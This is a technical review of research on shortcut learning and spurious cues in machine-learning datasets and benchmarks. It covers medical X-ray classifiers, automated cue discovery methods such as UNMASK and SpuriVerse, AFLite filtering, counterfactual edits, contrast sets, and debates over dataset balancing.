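Many medical classifiers now start from a general-purpose model trained on images without diagnostic labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

They used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, to build a COVID-19 detector. As in the earlier studies, they combined NIH X-rays with the collection of images from papers and websites. The detector's accuracy was 88.6% when they gave equal weight to images with and without COVID-19. It classified every NIH image correctly, but in the other collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

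To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an existing extension of relevance propagation that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, it highlighted text printed on the images. This could explain the false positives, since X-rays in that collection often have such text whatever the diagnosis. But some errors may have a medical cause, because the collection also includes X-rays of other lung infections that can look like COVID-19.

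Using the same method, researchers found that CLIP used a logo to match photographs of garbage trucks. When they added a logo to every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the shortcut.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple system that finds manufacturing defects by comparing each new image with pictures of defect-free products. It relied partly on fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing images, which removes some of that detail, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. They say they are the first to show that such problems are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every defect detector it tested.

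### Changes in medical datasets and tests

Some newer X-ray collections avoid the cues that affected the early COVID-19 datasets. The shortcut-detecting classifiers that found a problem in COVIDx found no sharpness or contrast cue in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of these, BIMCV, is related to the COVID-19 images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. DeGrave and colleagues paired those images with negative ones from a different collection, which may be why their networks still learned a shortcut. The classifiers can also miss cues that they were not built to detect.

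Developers can check for other problems before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarizes a large X-ray collection and selects images for people to review. It can help developers find differences in positioning or text annotations, but it doesn't show whether a trained model uses them.

Newer models still appear to rely on some old cues. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse on X-rays without chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can detect the condition by finding the tube, a danger Zech and colleagues described in 2018. Untreated cases may also be harder to see, which could explain part of the difference. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains, a model that relies on them might do well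 at a new hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Tests of these models can contain cues even when the images have no marks. In 2026, a text-only model built by Asadi and colleagues beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays.

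## Automated searches for cues nobody has named

Most tests for shortcuts work only if someone already suspects a particular cue. McCoy and colleagues had to think of word overlap before they could build HANS, and Sagawa and colleagues had to choose the background before they could measure worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Some methods work without a suspected cue, but they don't name the cue either. The Test-set Stress-Test shows that questions contain learnable patterns but doesn't identify them, and SpRAy sorts attribution maps into groups, but a person must work out what each group has in common. Researchers have since tried to automate more of the search by tracking how a model learns, by having a language model propose cues, and by working backwards from a model's mistakes.

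### Tracking how a model learns each example

A model that relies on a cue should quickly learn the training examples in which the cue points to the right label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed a way to find examples that a model learns quickly, though they were interested in the quality of training data in general. They record the probability that the model gives to an example's label after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

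confidence μ_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y_i | x_i)

variability σ_i = √[ (1/E) Σ_e (p_e(y_i | x_i) − μ_i)² ]

Here x_i is the example, y_i is its recorded label, E is the number of epochs, and p_e is the model's probability after epoch e. Three imaginary examples show the typical patterns:

| Probability of the recorded label after each of six epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
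| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Hard |

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped SNLI, MultiNLI and two other datasets in this way with RoBERTa. Most examples were easy. Many of the hard ones had wrong labels, such as an SNLI pair in which people walk down a street and the hypothesis "The pedestrians are outside" is labelled a contradiction. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample from SNLI and found that 76% of the examples a simple classifier had flagged for low confidence were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the others.

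An example can be easy because it contains a shortcut or because its answer is clear. If a model has learned that "not" indicates contradiction, it will find contradictions containing "not" easy. It will also find a pair easy if the premise describes a girl examining a rock and the hypothesis describes two men drafting a speech, which anyone would call a contradiction. The map doesn't separate these two kinds of easy example. Hard examples are also ambiguous, since they can include both labelling errors and correctly labelled examples in which a cue misleads the model.

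Some indirect evidence suggests that easy examples encourage shortcuts. On a task derived from SQuAD, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous third of the examples. It scored 83.9% on questions with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, compared with 81.7% after training on all the data and 78.3% after training on a random third. The easy examples may have taught word matching, which would explain the result, but the researchers did not check what those examples had in common.

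Removing all the easy examples can also keep a model from learning. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa did no better than guessing when it trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data. It learned the task once the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

### Cues written as executable rules

*UNMASK* presents a pipeline for text classifiers that names cues and then tests whether a classifier uses them. Its main idea is to have a language model write each suspected cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The pipeline has five steps:

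1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a hypothesis that contains "no", "not" or "never".
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description. GPT-4o repairs faulty rules, and a program merges near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests keep the rules that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The ten best by strength, coverage and precision go forward.
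4. The pipeline selects examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the right label, and Qwen3-32B checks the label without seeing the recorded one. The cue passes if the rewriting lowers the classifier's probability for the suggested label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

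GPT-4o proposed 625 rules from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and 172 remained after checking and merging. The table shows five of the ten final rules. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT | Classifiers that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
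| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Both sentences contain words like "all" or "never", but only one has a negative | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
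| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both classifiers were trained on the same data and tested on the same rewritten examples, so a count of words and labels could not have predicted this difference.

*UNMASK* also takes the last row as evidence that classifiers can ignore a strong association, but this is doubtful because BERT's drop of 7.4 points was almost as large as its drop for negation words. The cue failed the test largely because it is rare, which left only 27 usable rewrites, compared with 421 for negation.

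The MultiNLI experiment mainly shows that the pipeline can recover known cues, such as word overlap and negation. GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of these cues, so the result is weaker evidence that the pipeline would find unfamiliar ones.

The pipeline was also applied to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Six of the ten finalists were mentions of identities, such as religious or racial groups. They covered six of the eight identities the dataset's annotators had marked, all but "male" and "female". The other finalists included frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". All ten passed for both classifiers when the rewriting could remove several cues at once, but interjections failed for BERT when it removed one cue at a time.

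Insults had the largest effect, a drop of about 66 points. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so it's odd to count it as spurious. The test shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is relevant to the task.

The same problem appears in film reviews, where none of the 13 sentiment cues tested on two datasets passed. *UNMASK* describes this as correct because words like "superb" express what the classifier should detect. Insults express toxicity in much the same way, yet they passed. BERT probably handled the rewritten reviews because other words still conveyed the sentiment. The test therefore shows whether a classifier needs a pattern, not whether the pattern is spurious.

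The rewriting step made fairly few errors. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and judged that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the cue. However, the pipeline counts a cue as removed once its rule returns false, and the rules miss some cases. The negation rule includes "can't" but not "cannot". In one sample rewrite, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown", and the pipeline recorded the negation as removed. Such gaps could make a classifier seem less dependent on negation than it is. Removing several cues together makes a classifier seem more dependent on each cue than it is, because each one gets credit for the whole drop.

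Researchers can also use the rules to retrain models, because the rules sort examples into groups without human labels. The best of several methods raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups.

### Working backwards from mistakes

Images are harder to search with simple rules. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started instead with questions that a vision-language model had got wrong. They built a benchmark called SpuriVerse in five steps:

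1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o reviewed these errors and attributed 1,717 of them to spurious correlations, naming the likely cues. Two of the researchers accepted 194.
3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each accepted error, one with the cue and one without it. The right answer was the same for both.
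4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a pattern if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the pictures without the cue.

This left 124 patterns. In a typical case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy. Some patterns fit the idea of a spurious correlation only loosely. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for example, may just be a failure to tell the two apart.

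The last step is a causal check, but a lenient one, because with ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point difference is only three pictures. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every picture, with or without the cue, would still pass about 13% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, at least one of three such models would pass about 35% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, luck probably doesn't explain most of the passes, but it may explain some.

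Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, the generated pictures with the cues, and ordinary questions from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
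| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original questions. The researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes, so these low scores are less surprising. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, although the researchers had used three of the models to select those too. Warning the models about spurious features and asking them to describe any they saw raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, with little change on ordinary ones.

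### Training on some patterns and testing on others

Yang and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn to resist cues in general. They fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the patterns and tested them on patterns kept out of training. The table gives averages over five splits.

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen patterns | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen patterns | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
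|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen patterns but lowered it by 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, and that part of their normal accuracy comes from shortcuts.

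A cue in SpuriVerse itself complicates this explanation. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found that option B is correct in more than 60% of its questions. After they fine-tuned a Llama model on other data, its SpuriVerse score rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. When they shuffled the options, the score rose only from 39.8% to 40.2%. A model fine-tuned on SpuriVerse itself has even more opportunity to learn to favour B.

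The fine-tuned models may also have learned to avoid the most tempting answer. That answer is wrong in every training picture, much as the usual answer was often wrong in VQA-CP. On a yes/no question, rejecting it leaves only the correct answer. This habit would improve accuracy on unseen patterns and reduce it on ordinary questions, which is what happened. Neither explanation rules out some real improvement, since always choosing B would not reach 78%. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the cues, with the options shuffled, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

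### What each search requires and would miss

| | Dataset cartography | UNMASK | SpuriVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | For every training example | For the statistical tests, though not for proposing cues | Correct answers to the source questions |
| Access to the model | Its probabilities throughout training | The trained classifier's probabilities | Its answers only |
| Human review | Needed to find out what easy examples share | None built in, but needed to judge relevance | Needed to confirm the cues and check the pictures |
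| Guard against false alarms | None for cues | Repeated statistical tests and rewritten examples | Human review and matched pictures |
| Likely to miss | The identity of any cue | Topic, style and anything else that a simple rule can't express | Cues that seldom cause errors in the source questions |

The last limitation of SpuriVerse matters for benchmarks because the most effective cues there produce right answers. The copyright tag on the horse photographs helped a classifier recognize horses, so a search through the classifier's mistakes could easily have missed the tag. Dataset cartography might have placed those photographs among the easy ones, but it would not have identified the tag.

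*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies image search, so it needs neither labels nor errors. It uses a program to caption every image in a collection and extract the things the captions mention. It then compares how often each thing appears in a model's top results with how often it appears in the whole collection. In a search of face photographs for "good", for example, one model favoured smiling faces.

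The captions can contain mistakes without reversing the result, as long as the captioning program is more likely to mention a thing when it is present than when it is absent:

observed difference = (rate of correct mentions − rate of false mentions) × true difference

Suppose the program mentions a smile in 60% of smiling faces and 10% of the others. If the true share of smiling faces differs by 20 percentage points between the top results and the whole collection, the captions will show a difference of only 10 points. This calculation assumes that the program's 60% and 10% rates are the same in both groups, which may not be true if the top results are unusually clear pictures. The method also can't find cues that captions leave out, such as traces of the camera or of image compression.

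## How the findings changed dataset construction

Researchers who found shortcuts in finished datasets also tried to keep them out of new ones. Dataset builders now filter out examples that are too easy for a model, edit examples so that a small change reverses the answer, or ask people to write examples that a model gets wrong. These practices tend to lower models' scores, but a lower score doesn't prove that a shortcut is gone, because the builders may have removed sound examples that models answered correctly without using a shortcut.

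### AFLite and WinoGrande

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. Most come in pairs called twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. By 2019, models scored about 90% on a version of the challenge. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were using patterns in the wording.

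The researchers had crowd workers write 77,000 similar questions. Each pair of twins had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which made the topics more varied. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 passed. The researchers then filtered these with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded.
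2. RoBERTa turned each of the other 47,000 questions into a list of numbers.
3. They trained 64 linear classifiers to predict the right option from these numbers. Each classifier trained on a different random 10,000 questions and made predictions for the rest.
4. They scored each question by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
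6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions reached 0.75.

In the first pass, about 50 of the 64 classifiers predict the answer to each question. A question that 45 of them get right scores 0.90 and is a candidate for removal, while one that 30 get right scores 0.60 and stays. The filtering left 12,282 questions. SWAG's adversarial filtering replaced wrong answers and retrained its classifiers on the text each time. AFLite removes whole questions, and it runs faster because RoBERTa processes each question only once.

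AFLite removed a question in which a monkey plays with some balls and ignores some blocks because it finds "them" exciting. The positive word goes with the thing the monkey likes, which Sakaguchi and colleagues regard as a pattern specific to the dataset. Counting words would not have found this pattern, since "exciting" by itself favours neither option. But a person might answer in much the same way, because animals play with things they find exciting. AFLite can't distinguish a shortcut from this kind of reasoning. It used embeddings from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task, and these probably reflected anything the model had learned about the answer, whether through a shortcut or not.

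On the filtered test set, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. In a partial-input test that kept only the words near the pronoun and after it, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, the rate expected from guessing.

Another result supports the worry that filtering removes useful examples. RoBERTa also scored at chance when it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but it scored 74.7% on the same filtered test when it trained on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered training set. It had evidently learned something from the easier questions that also worked on questions without the easy patterns. The 79.1% comes from a model that also trained on the removed questions, which Sakaguchi and colleagues released as extra training data.

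Filtering also removed one question from some of the twin pairs. A rule that chooses the same option for both twins gets exactly one right, so complete pairs protect a test against many cues. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. It also reports that many of the filtered sentences don't meet the original challenge's criteria.

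### Filtering SNLI and ImageNet

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to datasets that other researchers had released. The table shows the effect on SNLI of using different models to supply the filter's input.

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with ESIM | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
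| Filtered with BERT | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The smaller amount of training data explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of the same size as the last set. The filter clearly weakened the hypothesis-only cues, although 48.5% is still well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

Le Bras and colleagues consider the filtered scores a more accurate estimate of what models can do. That is doubtful, because RoBERTa's score varied by 16 points depending on which model was used for filtering, and was lowest when RoBERTa itself was used in the filtering. Human scores, which the researchers calculated from SNLI's original annotations, also fell by about 10 points. The filter therefore left a larger share of pairs whose labels people disagree about. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that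 the filter may remove examples that are easy for good reasons.

Test sets that AFLite did not filter are more informative. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that AFLite kept, then tested it on the HANS examples where word-overlap shortcuts fail.

| Training data | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
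| Filtered third | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

RoBERTa did better when trained on the filtered third than on the full dataset, so the filtering probably reduced its reliance on these shortcuts. However, its scores for the constituent shortcut varied widely between training runs. On the other inference tests, the filtered third and the full dataset gave similar results. On questions that required world knowledge, RoBERTa did best when trained on the random third.

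The results for photographs were less encouraging. AFLite kept varied ImageNet pictures, such as one of a butterfly's cocoon, and removed many that resembled one another. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, a network scored 10.4% after training on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. The removed photographs were therefore useful for training, even if they were poor test items.

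### Editing examples to reverse the answer

VQA v2 had paired each question with two similar photographs that required different answers. Text is easier to change than photographs, so in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to create pairs by editing film reviews. The workers reversed each review's sentiment while changing as little as possible. One review mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The edited version replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating to 8 stars.

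Editing reviews to reverse their sentiment can break a spurious correlation that no one has identified. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative sentiment. A worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to delete "horror", so the word appears with both labels once the original and edited reviews are combined.

The researchers compared a linear classifier, which used only the frequencies of words, with BERT.

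| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier did no better than guessing on reviews edited by the workers, while BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points. Training on both original and edited reviews made both models more accurate on the edited ones, but one or two points less accurate on the originals than training on the same number of ordinary reviews. The combined training also raised BERT's accuracy on other collections, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts. However, workers spent about five minutes on each edit, while ordinary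 reviews with ratings are plentiful.

For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to make each of the other two labels correct in turn. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs and 54.3% on pairs with edited premises. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones scored 64.6% on pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% for BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary pairs, the model trained with edited pairs scored about 4 points lower than the one trained only on ordinary pairs.

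The edits greatly weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut because the same hypothesis now appeared with three premises, each giving a different label. A hypothesis-only network scored 44.0% on SNLI after training on the mixed data and 60.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

It is less clear whether the edits make models better at inference in general. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on SNLI data augmented with the edits generalized no better than models trained on unaugmented data. The editors may also have left patterns of their own, since BERT distinguished edited film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

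Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show how always reversing the label can cause trouble. Suppose that 70% of the original reviews containing "horror" are negative and that editors leave the word in place. If they reverse every label, only 30% of the edited reviews containing it are negative, so the correlation has changed direction. If they reverse half the labels at random, the share is

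0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

and the correlation disappears. The researchers found this difference in real data. In edited questions from BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, the edits had changed the answer for a typical word about 43% of the time, and almost no words still predicted the answer to a statistically significant degree. In a set of edited film reviews, where the label had always changed, individual words predicted the label about as well as before. Mixing originals with their edited versions avoids the problem, but a test made only of edited examples may reward a model that uses a cue backwards, as VQA-CP did.

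### Contrast sets

Researchers can also edit the test examples without changing the training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test example and a few slightly different versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. For example, a sentence might correctly describe two dogs facing each other in a photograph, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Experts, often the people who had built the original dataset, wrote the new versions. Most versions took one to three minutes to write.

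The table shows the four datasets on which the researchers also tested people. The "whole set" column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model got every version right, including the original.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, whole set | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
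| PERSPECTRUM (support for a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People's scores fell much less than the models', so the edited examples were only slightly harder. The people tested were researchers from the same team, though none had written the examples they answered. The whole-set scores are low partly because a model must get every version in a set right to get credit. If a model's errors on the two versions of a film review were unrelated, it would get both right 0.938 × 0.842 ≈ 79% of the time, close to the actual 77.8%.

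The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, which tests reasoning about the numbers and events in a passage. Some edits added reasoning steps, which makes a question harder for anyone. But the model did even worse, at 47.3, on edits that changed the order of events. DROP's original questions usually mentioned events in the same order as the passage, so the model had probably been using that order as a cue.

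Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model has learned a wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, since no one can write every variation. They also advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

### Writing examples that fool a model

Other researchers asked people to write examples that would fool a model. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) gave workers a premise and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would label wrongly. Other people then checked that the intended label was right. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model for each. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described a website where people could do the same for several language tasks. They hoped that a benchmark that kept changing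 would stay useful longer than a fixed one.

The resulting questions were hard. In one experiment, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round of ANLI. It scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three rounds, compared with 92.6% on SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test with the nouns removed suggests that ANLI also contains fewer simple cues than MultiNLI.

Training on examples written to fool a model does not reliably improve performance on other data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on varied, ordinary questions from other sources. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the collection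 method caused the difference, at least for reading comprehension.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using adversarially collected data as a test. Writers have little reason to include anything the model already handles well, so the test may leave out much of the skill it is supposed to measure. It will also produce low scores even if its questions are invalid or its labels wrong. Bowman and Dahl therefore argue that adversarial collection doesn't address the main causes of bad benchmarks.

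### Whether a single word should predict the answer

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues propose a very strict standard for when a dataset is balanced enough: in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. For example, "amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but competent readers know that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so they look at the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that a practical review classifier should use the word, but their standard is for data meant to show whether a machine understands how words combine.

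They measure departures from this standard with a z-statistic, which compares how often a word occurs with a label to how often it would if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected without any association. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 examples of a task with three equally common labels, and 45% of them have the same label:

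z = (0.45 − 0.333) / √( 0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000 ) ≈ 7.8

Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, a z-score of about 5, because they tested 28,000 words from SNLI at once. A word that has the same label in 45% of its examples would clearly count as an artifact if it were common enough. If it occurred in only 20 examples, the same 45% would give a z-score of 1.1, which could easily be chance.

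Gururangan and colleagues ranked words in SNLI by pointwise mutual information, which, apart from their adjustment for rare words, measures only how unevenly a word is spread across the labels. A word that appears with one label 45% of the time would rank low, even if it were common. The z-statistic also picks out common words that favor one label only slightly. In SNLI, its two highest-scoring words for neutral hypotheses and premises were "for" and "to".

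Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Suppose a task has two labels, and writers throw away 20% of the negative examples they think of that contain "amazing". According to Gardner and colleagues' model of biased writing, the share of positive examples among those that remain is

1 / (2 − 0.20) ≈ 56%

The same bias gives a z of about 1.1 with 100 such examples and about 11 with 10,000. With the larger number, the bias is easy to detect and a model can learn it more reliably.

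To see whether models pick up these slight leanings, the researchers gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word had a high z for that label than when it had a low z. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is too little to remove all shortcuts, and that balancing everything would leave nothing to learn. They give a training set of four phrases:

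| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorize the pairs of words and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". The builder could balance the pairs too, but then the data would contain no evidence of what "not" does. By the same reasoning, a dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balancing would be useful.

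They also doubt that dataset builders should aim for complete balance. People understand incomplete statements by assuming what is usually true, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A gift can disappoint, but a model that had learned nothing about the usual case would understand less. Instead of more balancing, they recommend giving models more context, letting them decline to answer or ask for clarification, and relying less on large task-specific training sets.

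Schwartz and Stanovsky argue on practical grounds that stronger models soon do well on each newly filtered dataset. Within a year or two of release, the best scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, much as they had on SWAG. These increases don't show how much of the improvement came from shortcuts, since the newer models were also better at language. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalize.

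Gardner and colleagues are mainly concerned with measuring understanding, and Schwartz and Stanovsky with teaching it, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A test set can leave out typical examples so that they don't hide a model's weakness, while the training data keeps them. WinoGrande took roughly this approach, filtering the test set but releasing the easier questions for training.

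Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether correlations are the right thing to measure. He uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can be correlated with the label even if changing the word would never change the label. Conversely, "not" has no correlation with sentiment in the four phrases above, although removing it reverses their meaning. Dataset builders can therefore use a z-statistic to find words to examine, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them are a problem.

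### What benchmark builders do now

Nobody seems to have counted how many new benchmarks include checks for shortcuts, so the evidence comes from individual papers. Partial-input tests are now familiar in work on image benchmarks. Brown and colleagues report that the builders of MMStar and MMMU-Pro used text-only models to filter questions. But those builders set out to study shortcuts, so their practice may not be typical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which 58% of the questions come with images, but its main results include no scores for models tested without the images.

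Many builders also keep their test answers secret, which makes the test harder for a model to memorize. It doesn't remove shortcuts, because secret questions written in the same way contain the same cues. WinoGrande's test answers are not public, so researchers often report scores on its public validation questions instead, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, but they run a public leaderboard so that outsiders can still compare models.

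Selecting questions that models fail has moved from training data to some of the best-known tests. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, Phan and colleagues tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. The best model in their paper scored 8%, partly because of how they chose the questions. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

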